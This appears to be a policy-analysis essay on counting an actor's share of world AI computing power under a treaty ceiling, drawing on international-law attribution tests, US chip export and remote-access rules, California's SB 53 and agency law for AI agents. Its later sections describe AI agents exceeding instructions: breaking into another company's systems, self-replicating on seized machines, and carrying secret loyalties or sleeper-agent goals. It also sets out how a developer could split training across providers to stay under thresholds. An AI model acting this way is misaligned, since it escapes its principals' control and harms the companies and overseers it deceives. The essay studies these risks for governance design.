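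*World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) explains that Serbia was therefore not liable for committing genocide, but had broken its duty to prevent it. That duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, a much weaker tie than control. The Court awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the killings.

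| Test | What a court must find | What counts as the state's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | The group is merely the state's instrument | Everything the group does in that role |
| Overall control | The state finances or equips an organised group and helps plan its general military activity | Everything the group does, even against instructions |
| Effective control | The state directed or controlled the particular operation | Acts in that operation |

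Both courts have critics. Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, argued that the ICJ had never shown that state practice supported effective control. The ICJ's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented in 2007 partly because he thought the test let states pursue criminal policies through proxies. A state can also avoid responsibility under this test by supervising less, since vague orders leave no specific act to attribute to it. The legal scholar Marko Milanović argued that the ICTY had confused classifying a war with deciding who is responsible for acts committed in it. The overall control test is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much help with planning is enough.

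### Attributing acts and attributing capacity

All three tests assign responsibility for things people have already done. A ceiling limits what an actor can do, so it has to count strength that nobody has used yet.

Suppose a state pays and commands a militia of 10,000 fighters and directs a single raid by 200 of them. Under the effective control test, the state is responsible for the raid, but none of the militia counts as the state's before then, and the other 9,800 fighters never do, although they would obey the same commander tomorrow. A ceiling based on this test would undercount the state's power, because a neighbouring state has to plan for all 10,000 fighters.

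A state can also become responsible for what a group does by publicly approving it. The ICJ found that the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but that their occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it. Such approval is poor evidence that the group would obey the state's next order.

The Court's 2007 reasoning leaves room for a broader test in a ceiling. If classifying a war and assigning blame for a massacre can require different tests, counting an actor's strength can also require a different test from assigning blame. A treaty could use overall control to count strength and keep effective control for assigning blame.

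Officials could also look at what happened when a state cut off its support. The contras still had more than 10,000 fighters when American military aid ended in 1984, and they kept fighting, though private donors and continued "humanitarian" aid helped. Yugoslavia broke off relations with the Bosnian Serbs in August 1994 and closed the border to most goods. The ICTY's appeals judges concluded that the Bosnian Serbs soon had little choice but to submit. By the end of August 1995 they had agreed to join a delegation to peace talks in which Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had the casting vote.

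The appeals judges probably read too much into this. A year passed between the cut-off and the agreement, and in the first month Bosnian Serb voters overwhelmingly rejected an international peace plan. Military defeats in the summer of 1995 gave Bosnian Serb leaders another reason to yield. Even a quick surrender would mainly show that Belgrade could stop the army from fighting, which is a lesser power than being able to use it for any purpose.

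### Forces a state cannot restrain

The main objection to a looser test is that it holds a state responsible for forces it can't restrain. Tadić's lawyers made this argument against the prosecution's proposed "demonstrable link" test, which was looser than overall control. The same objection applies to a ceiling. Suppose a treaty limits a state to 100,000 troops. The state has 90,000 of its own, and officials count a militia of 10,000 toward its total. If the militia recruits another 5,000 against the state's wishes, the state must dismiss 5,000 of its own soldiers or break the treaty. The militia's leaders could use the threat of recruiting to demand more money.

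The objection is weaker against a ceiling than against a finding of genocide, because an actor can exceed a ceiling without anyone committing a crime. The state also chose to build up the militia. But counting the militia forever would be unfair, so a treaty could stop counting it once the state had ended its support and the militia had acted independently for a fixed period.

A treaty body could presume that a state controls an armed group, as it could with companies, and let the state try to disprove it. In one case before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which settled disputes after the 1979 revolution, Iran denied that the revolutionary guards who expelled an American family had acted for the government. According to the ICTY, the tribunal presumed that they had and left Iran to prove otherwise.

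Computers are easier to redirect than fighters. The contras wanted to defeat Nicaragua's government, and the United States probably could not have sent them to fight in Africa. A principal that can choose what a data centre runs can usually switch the machines from one job to another. The case for counting unused capacity is therefore stronger for data centres than for militias.

### State P's score

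To apply these tests to companies, suppose that Company N does only what State P decides. P also finances Company S and helps plan its work, and does the same for Company T through S, but S and T normally choose their own jobs. On the day of the count, P is directing a job on a quarter of S's machines, which amounts to 1 point.

| Test | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | 18 + 2 | 20% |
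| Effective control on the day of the count | 18 + 2 + 1 | 21% |
| Overall control | 18 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 27% |
| Capacity to influence | 18 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 6 | 38% |

Laboratory L depends on P but plans its own research, so it does not meet the overall control test. State Q doesn't either, because the Tadić judges distinguished overall control from cooperation between allies. L and Q both count under the last test, which uses the ICJ's standard for the duty to prevent genocide and would cover almost anyone P can pressure. None of the four sums includes the 3% in R, because the tests concern people and organisations, and P's software does the work on those machines.

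Under the effective control test, P could cut its total to 20% by ending its job at S before officials arrived. In a crisis it could take over all the machines in S and T, bringing its total to 18 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 27%. The overall control test gives the same 27% before the crisis, while officials still have time to make P reduce it.

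## Chips and rented computing power: US export rules of 2025 and 2026

No test so far settles whose total should include R, the 3% of the world's computing power that State P rents abroad. American export officials have faced the same problem with real chips, because a company barred from buying a chip can often rent time on one. Their rules of 2025 and 2026 attribute chips by where they are, who owns them and who uses them.

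### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing and sorts countries into three groups.

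| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland | A fixed allocation for each country |
| Countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran | None |

BIS measures chips in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Each country in the middle group could receive about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

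A company could avoid its host country's allocation by getting approval from BIS, and the kind of approval depended on where the company was headquartered. Companies could seek universal approval if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States or an allied country, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that these companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, and American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore place 250,000 outside the allied group but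 only 70,000 in India, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance.

Companies from the middle group could apply for national approval, which gave them their own allocation in a particular country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that one approved company could get more than six times as much computing power as its whole country.

BIS explained that chips under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's allocation, while chips sent to approved companies did not. So a thousand chips in one Indian data centre could count toward India's allocation, an Indian company's own allocation or an American cloud company's 7%. BIS recognised that different parties might own the building, own the chips and use the chips, and it told the chips' owner to apply for approval.

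The percentages did not limit anyone's share of the world total. A company that doubled its chips at home could also double its chips in India. The country allocations were fixed amounts, but approved companies could build far beyond them. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster), so nobody knows whether companies would have moved their headquarters to get better terms.

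### Renting chips that one may not buy

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that this rule covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). But BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese company could apparently rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for rented chips to a surge in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, though it also suggests that smugglers sent some of those chips on to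 China.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau, China or one of some 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. If a data centre starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

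"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s, or five racks of a newer Nvidia system. This threshold is about 0.04% of the 1.74 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the clause giving existing services 90 days to get a licence uses the word without defining it. Morrison Foerster assume the same threshold applies there.

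The threshold is based on the chips' total speed, regardless of how long the customer uses them. A company would exceed it by renting 760 H100s for a day but not by renting 750 for a year.

### Affiliates, intermediaries and added countries

The new rule depends mainly on where a customer is headquartered, whereas the suspended Affiliates Rule depended on a 50% ownership stake. The next table shows how the new rule applies to several customers that rent more than 12 million TPP.

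| Customer | Does the data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Singapore company that trains a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Singapore company that supplies its models to a Chinese company | Yes |
| A Singapore company with no parent, controlled by a person in China | Unclear |
| A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States | Not under this rule |

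The second and third rows follow from the word "for" in the rule, which covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes training models for such a company or providing models to it. The third row is too broad for a ceiling, because if a developer sells a finished model to State P, P can use the model but can't choose what the developer's computers do next.

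Law firms disagree about how broadly to read the fourth row. Exporters must find out whether a data centre checks its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as covering any company that people in a listed country own or control. Holland & Knight say only that the instructions seem to extend "ultimate parent" to include control. The broader reading is easier to defend as policy, since a company can move its headquarters without changing who runs it.

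If a data centre won't or can't provide this information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping anything, as under the Affiliates Rule.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control on chips "for" Chinese companies. It now says the control has always applied when such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. This works like full counting with a threshold based on use. In a data centre with 1,000 H100s, all the chips are "for" a Chinese company that uses 501 of them, but none are if it uses 499. The new threshold of 758 chips doesn't cover either case, because the company rents fewer than that, but it does cover a company that rents 2,000 chips in a data centre of 10,000.

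Location still matters for some buyers. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules because one has an American parent. (Holland & Knight also list new restrictions on the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's own summary does not mention.)

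### Early objections

BIS can regulate shipments but may lack the legal power to regulate cloud services. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law.

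The new reading of the 2023 control has also drawn criticism, because it means companies may have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it. BIS advises them to report themselves. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS can reply that its 2009 advice was about selling computing time, while the 2023 control was about shipping chips. Even so, a company that had read the 2009 advice could reasonably have thought renting was allowed.

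According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a data centre with existing services must have received its licence by February 17, 2027, not just applied for it. Companies may comment on the rule until January 19.

BIS answers the general complaint in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which presents the rule as a way to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. This is a strong argument, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them in another country.

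### Dividing a training run among providers

A developer can train one large model in several data centres at once. Each site gets a copy of the model and a different part of the training data. The developer trains the copies separately for a while, averages the changes and continues from the result. Averaging less often requires less network capacity between sites, though the model may turn out worse. The developer can also use the sites in turn, training at one for a month and then moving the saved model to the next.

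Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of 12 unrelated providers. Each provider supplies 700 × 15,832 = 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold of 12 million. Together they supply 133 million, 11 times the threshold. If the 8,400 chips average 40% of their top speed, they can do a little over 10²⁶ operations in a year. California law treats a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model.

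Whether the developer stays under a threshold depends on what officials add together.

| Rule | What officials add together |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, country allocation | Licensed chips in one country that belong to companies without their own approval |
| Remote-access rule | Computing power at one data centre or across "linked" data centres |
| California's SB 53, model threshold | All the computation that goes into one model, wherever it runs |

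Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", according to the definition quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026). The link can be digital, so a single provider gains nothing by spreading a customer's computing over several connected sites.

The 12 unrelated providers are a harder case. BIS could argue that the developer's training software links them. But the exporter or data centre must know about the forbidden use, or be aware of a high probability of it. Each provider sees only a customer with 700 chips. If the developer uses the providers in turn, it never has more than 700 chips at one time, and there may be no link between them.

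According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also leaves open whether officials should add separate customers together. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each at one site have 7.9 million TPP each, or 15.8 million together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to keep a running total for each customer group across linked sites. A ceiling would need a similar total for each principal, but across every provider in the world. Adding unrelated customers together because they come from the same country would repeat the problem with the Treasury's sanctions rule, which combines the stakes of unconnected people.

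*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering chips globally and checking the identity of the customers who use them. A registry alone would show where the chips were, but not that 12 customers in 12 countries had the same parent company. To discover that, officials would have to combine the customer records, which cloud companies would probably resist giving to a foreign or international body.

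### Affiliates in California's AI law

SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts operations for each model, which avoids the problem of split providers. The total includes the original training and the developer's later changes, such as fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act also counts by model and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Unlike that presumption, SB 53 also considers the developer's size, placing heavier duties on a frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its controller, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $80 million, its majority owner $300 million and a sister company $150 million. The total is $530 million, so the laboratory has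 the heavier duties. If the owner reduced its stake to 27% and kept no other control, only the laboratory's own $80 million would count.

SB 53 does not count the revenue of large investors and suppliers toward a laboratory's total unless there is a relationship of control. A laboratory that sells very little can therefore spend billions of investors' money on chips and stay below the revenue threshold. Revenue is a reasonable sign of who can afford SB 53's paperwork, but it would be a poor measure for a ceiling on computing power.

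The law can also count the same money twice. If one parent controls two laboratories, its $300 million counts toward both. This does no harm because SB 53, unlike a ceiling on shares, doesn't divide a fixed total among laboratories.

### State P's score

Suppose company D owns the machines in R, the machines are in country H, and everything else in the world counts once. The table starts from the 25% that P reaches with a 50% ownership threshold and changes only how R counts.

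| Basis for counting R | Whose total includes R's 3% | P's aggregate share | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | H | 25% | 100% |
| Title | D | 25% | 100% |
| Use | P | 18 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 28% | 100% |
| All three | H, D and P | 28% | 100 + 3 + 3 = 106% |

Counting R three times makes the shares add up to 106%, although the amount of computing power has not changed. When shares add up to 100%, a 25% ceiling requires at least four actors to hold computing power. If the treaty counted every machine toward three different actors, the shares would add up to 300% and the same ceiling would require at least 12.

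Counting each machine only once avoids this. It counts toward the principal that decides what it runs, or toward its owner if nobody rents it. P's total is then 28%, and D's falls by the 3 points it rents out. The rule would also have to apply when it lowers P's total. If P rented out 2 of its own 18 points to an independent company that chose its own jobs, P's total would fall to 26%.

The rule would have to add up everything P rents, however small each contract is. If the treaty ignored rentals below 1% of the world total, P could divide R among six owners at 0.5% each and be counted at 25% again.

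Counting by use leaves out H's power over R, even though H could seize the machines or cut off their electricity. A separate territorial ceiling, like the one in the adapted CFE treaty, could cover H's share. R would count once under each ceiling, and each set of shares would still add up to 100%.

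## AI agents acting for a principal

Officials can count rented computers by use only if they can tell who is using them. State P's AI agents on the machines in R choose many of their own steps and may run on a model that another company developed. The model's developer, the machines' owner and the customer can be three separate parties, each with some control over what the agents do.

### A bank's agents

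Suppose a bank uses 2,000 agents to review loan applications and writes their instructions. The agents all run on the same model, which a laboratory trained. The laboratory rents machines from a cloud company and sells the bank access to the model.

If the agents belong to whoever instructs them, they belong to the bank, which decides what files they read and what they look for. The laboratory has also shaped their behaviour, for example by training the model to refuse to help with fraud. But it applies the same rules to every customer and doesn't choose the tasks customers give their agents. If the bank hired a consulting firm to write the instructions, the agents would still belong to the bank as long as it could overrule the firm.

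The bank can stop the agents by ending the job, the laboratory by cutting off access to the model, and the cloud company by switching off the machines. Only the laboratory can retrain the model, which would change how the agents behave for all its customers at once. If the bank had its own copy of the model and ran it on its own machines, the laboratory could neither stop the agents nor retrain them.

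Sometimes no single party can stop an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes VERA, a design in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If two banks each authorised the same agent, neither could end its access alone.

Anthropic screens every agent action on its main internal platform before it happens. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 the screening system checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Anthropic also directs those agents, whereas an outside firm that only did the screening could veto any action but could not assign the agents tasks.

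The third test is who benefits. Suppose the agents save the bank $10 million a month, and the laboratory pays the cloud company $1 million out of the fees it charges the bank. The table ignores all other costs.

| Party | Monthly gain if the laboratory charges $3 million | Monthly gain if it charges $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $7 million | $4 million |
| Laboratory | $2 million | $5 million |
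| Cloud company | $1 million | $1 million |

When the price doubles, the laboratory becomes the largest beneficiary, even though the agents' work and instructions have not changed. Benefit is therefore a poor basis for attribution, but it can help expose a nominee. If Company N paid for agents that sent all their reports to State P, officials would have reason to ask who was really instructing the agents.

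A ceiling limits how much AI an actor can direct, so the best test for counting an agent is who instructs it. Two banks that use the same model therefore remain separate actors, as do landlords who use the same pricing software.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. A person has *actual authority* if the principal's words or conduct lead that person to reasonably believe that the principal wants them to act. A person has *apparent authority* if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the person may act for the principal.

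Suppose a bank tells a loan officer he can approve loans of up to $50,000, and he signs one for $80,000. He had no actual authority to approve it. But if the bank gave him a title and an office that would make a borrower think he did, the bank may have to honour the loan. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rule lets people do business without investigating every representative they meet.

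These rules don't fit software well. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which American courts often consult, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is a tool of the person who uses it. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how the old doctrines will adapt to systems that learn and act on their own.

Courts can often reach the same result without calling the software an agent. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that it was not liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

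Some legislatures have ruled out similar defences. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a related rule for its consumer-protection laws in 2024. Defendants in California can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else shares the fault. If the bank's agents wrongly rejected an applicant and he sued, the bank and the laboratory could therefore each argue that the other was at fault, but not that the software had acted on its own.

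A treaty could copy this rule to stop P from claiming that its agents in R acted for themselves. It would still need another rule to choose between P and the model's developer. Apparent authority would not help there, because it depends on what an outsider reasonably believed, not on what P can direct.

### Why the number of agents is a poor measure

Once officials know whose agents they are, they need a way to measure them. Counting them is unreliable because an operator can change the number almost at will. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an *agent instance* as a model running for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and history. Suppose the bank's computers can produce 100,000 words a minute. They can run 1,000 agents at 100 words a minute each, or 10,000 at 10 words each, so the bank can have ten times as many agents without producing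 any more words.

If a ceiling were based on the number of agents, an actor's share would also depend on how its rivals organised their work. Suppose P has 30,000 of the world's 150,000 agents, or 20%. A rival then divides the work of its 20,000 agents among 100,000. The world total rises to 230,000 and P's share falls to 13%, although neither state has gained or lost any computing power.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The figure covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so it excludes agents working for Anthropic's customers.

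The count of 30,000 agents may also exaggerate how much work they were doing. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia's report on the company's study of its own staff. If all 30,000 agents worked around the clock, they would work about 36 times as many hours as 3,500 people working 40 hours a week. But the study found that by August agents worked only six hours for every human hour. It also found that agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. Excluding that time would lower the ratio from 36 to about seven, so waiting could explain most of the gap, though the figures may not all cover the same agents.

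### Computing power, work and authority

Officials could instead measure the computing power the agents use, the work they do or the authority they have.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How much the agents could do with their machines | Differences in efficiency between models, and powers that need little computing |
| Work done | What the agents have produced | Work they could do but haven't done yet |
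| Authority granted | What the agents may do without asking anyone | What they can do without permission |

Computing power is the hardest of the three to inflate, because extra copies of a model don't create extra chips. Officials can also measure it without counting agents separately. Chan and colleagues point out that one piece of hardware can process requests for several instances together. If the bank's agents and a hospital's agents share a machine, officials can divide its capacity between the two according to how much each uses.

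The amount of work agents do is closer to what people care about, but harder to compare between actors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves. As Mint explains, Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Because this figure is a share of one company's research, a ten-person laboratory could report 90% and still produce far less. P could also lower its score by pausing its agents before each count.

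Computing power doesn't measure how much authority an AI agent has. One agent that can move a billion dollars may matter more than 10,000 agents that summarise letters, and a small model that needs few chips could still control dangerous weapons. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This is a ceiling on authority, though they don't give a number.

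Different kinds of authority are hard to add up because there is no obvious common unit for spending money and firing a missile. Even a spending limit can understate how much can be spent. Suppose a bank lets an agent spend $10 million, and the agent creates 20 sub-agents, each with a copy of its permission. If suppliers check each sub-agent separately, the sub-agents may together be able to spend $200 million.

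*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. Each purchase must fall within both a per-transaction limit and an aggregate limit. The system reserves the money against the aggregate limit before it issues a single-use credential, so two sub-agents can't spend the same dollars. The 20 sub-agents then share one $10 million limit, which officials would count once. The system checks human representatives against the same record of authority, so the bank couldn't hide authority by moving it from agents to staff.

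### Identifiers and delegation records

Officials also need evidence of who instructs an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Two customers' agents may run on the same model, so an identifier for the model alone could not tell them apart.

Chan and colleagues add *identity binding*, which means checking a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An identifier could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The login tokens that agents use today can't do this, because each works with only one service.

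South and colleagues propose a more detailed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

1. A bank employee logs in through an identity provider, which issues a token identifying her.
2. She registers the agent, which gets a token of its own with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities.
3. She signs a third token that refers to the first two and authorises the agent to act for her. It might let the agent read credit records until Friday but not change them.
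4. A credit bureau checks all three tokens before it gives the agent any data.

Ordinary software needs to be able to enforce the limits. An instruction such as "don't touch sensitive files" leaves the model to decide what is sensitive, and an attacker may be able to persuade it to interpret the instruction differently. South and colleagues would let a model translate such instructions into precise permissions for the employee to approve, although she might miss a mistake.

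| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which instance acted, and which agent created it if the record includes that link | Who gave the instructions |
| Identity binding | Which person or company officials linked to the agent | Whether that person or company is a nominee |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | Whether the agent obeyed, and how much computing power it used |

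Officials can identify the wrong principal even when all three records are accurate. If State P told Company N's staff what to authorise, every signature would be genuine and every token would name N. To find P, officials would have to trace N's owners, contracts and managers, as they would if N held a data centre.

Delegation records also depend on agents dealing with outsiders. The agent shows the bank's token to the credit bureau because it needs the bureau's data. An agent that designs weapons inside P's own data centre may never have to show anyone a token. A treaty body that relied on these records could therefore miss P's military research entirely, even if it had detailed records of P's purchases.

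Requiring certificates might not solve this. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with a well-known privacy certificate were less trustworthy than websites without one. The certifier often skipped checks it claimed to make. A principal with something to hide also has more reason than most to acquire a respectable-looking record.

Privacy is another objection. A provider that handles every login can track a user's agents from one service to the next, and a central register to enforce a ceiling would extend this surveillance worldwide. The treaty body could reduce the risk by collecting only a total for each principal, but it would then have to trust the totals that providers reported.

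Government work on standards is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper about a possible project on agents' identity and authority, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent to a human user, how to revoke its credentials and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. A permanent identity would make it easier to count a principal's agents over time.

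The project would first cover agents inside businesses and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start, since a business can monitor its own systems, but a ceiling on one actor's power would have to cover external agents too. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the agency has published a summary of them and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

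### Agents that exceed their instructions

A record of what a principal authorised doesn't settle who should be held responsible when an agent exceeds that authority. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

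If P's agents in R stop following instructions, P may still control the machines they run on. If P can shut the agents down and start other software, R's 3% should remain in P's total.

The harder case is when the agents break into another company's data centre, with 1% of the world's computing power, and run copies of themselves there. That 1% should count toward P if P can direct the copies, even though P neither owns nor rents the machines. Otherwise, counting it would overstate P's power and could put P over the ceiling by accident, as could happen to a state whose militia recruits more fighters against its wishes.

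But leaving the 1% out whenever P says it has lost control would invite abuse, because P could tell its agents to seize machines and then claim they had escaped. P is also best placed to know what its agents are doing, and it chose to run them. A treaty could therefore count the machines toward P until P showed that it could not direct the copies. It could also give P a short period to help remove the copies before treating the excess as a breach.

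If P did show this, nobody would be directing the copies, and the 1% would not count toward any actor's total. The copies might be more dangerous than any state near its ceiling, but an order to reduce a share would not stop them. P could still have to pay for the damage they caused.

### Secret loyalties

An agent can also follow every instruction it receives while secretly serving someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how the head of an AI company might arrange this. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually governments and armies use the models without knowing that the models are loyal to him.

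A human conspirator has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them may reveal the plot. A few compromised AI systems, however, could produce an entire workforce. Researchers have built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A secretly loyal AI workforce would require much more capable systems than existed in 2025, and testers would have to miss the loyalty.

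If the laboratory in the bank's case had done this, the test of who instructs the agents would give the wrong answer. The agents would review loans for the bank until the head of the laboratory wanted them to do something else. Suppose 40 customers each use 1% of the world's computing power to run the laboratory's model, and the laboratory has 5% of its own. The official count would put each customer at 1% and the laboratory at 5%, but the head of the laboratory might command 45% in a crisis.

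Counting every customer's agents toward the developer, because it could have given them a secret loyalty, would treat sales as proof of secret control. A laboratory could exceed the ceiling by selling a useful model to 40 banks, even if it had no control over how they used it. The customers would also be counted as having no AI of their own.

Proof that a model is secretly loyal to another principal would justify counting its agents toward that principal's total. Customers would presumably stop using the model once they found out, so officials would rarely have to count the agents that way for long. The danger is greatest while the loyalty is undetected, and an attribution rule that requires proof has no effect during that period.

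Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concentrate on prevention. They want independent auditors to examine models, training data and code, and they want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. A treaty could support this by separately limiting the share of the world's computing power that runs any one developer's models. This limit would not require proof of disloyalty, and each customer's agents would still count toward the customer's own total. It would also restrict honest developers with popular models, which is a real drawback if the best model is much better or safer than the others.

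AI agents can also be openly loyal to one person. The three authors imagine a head of state who insists that military robots obey him, while the rules don't specify what the robots should do if his orders are illegal. Under a ceiling on states' power, the robots count toward the state whether they are loyal to it or to him. If the ceiling also applied to individuals, the robots might have to count toward the head of state.

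### State P's score

The next table starts from P's 28%, which assumes a 50% ownership threshold and counts rented computers by use. It adds Company M, which has 2% of the world's computing power and no other tie to P, and State W, which may have secretly influenced the model that P's agents run on.

| Finding about the agents in R | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| They follow P's instructions | 18 + 4 + 3 + 3 | 28% |
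| The same, but officials count R's machines and agents separately | 28 + 3 | 31% |
| They also choose what M's machines run, on P's instructions | 28 + 2 | 30% |
| They are secretly loyal to W | 28 − 3 | 25% |

The 31% figure is wrong because P's total already includes R's machines, which P uses to run the agents. P's share would be the same whether it ran a thousand agents on them or a million.

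Company M's 2% adds to P's share because the agents' authority lets P use machines outside R. Other kinds of authority would need a separate ceiling. Suppose AI agents worldwide may spend up to $200 billion a day without a person's approval, and P's agents in R may spend $60 billion of that. These agents use 3% of the world's computing power but hold 30% of the spending authority, so they alone would put P over a 25% ceiling on spending authority.

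In the last row, R's 3% moves from P's total to W's, and P appears to comply with the ceiling because it has lost control of its own agents. If the same model also chose the jobs on the 18% that P holds directly, P would be left with the 7% in Companies S and T. W would gain 21% of the world's computing power without owning or renting any machines.
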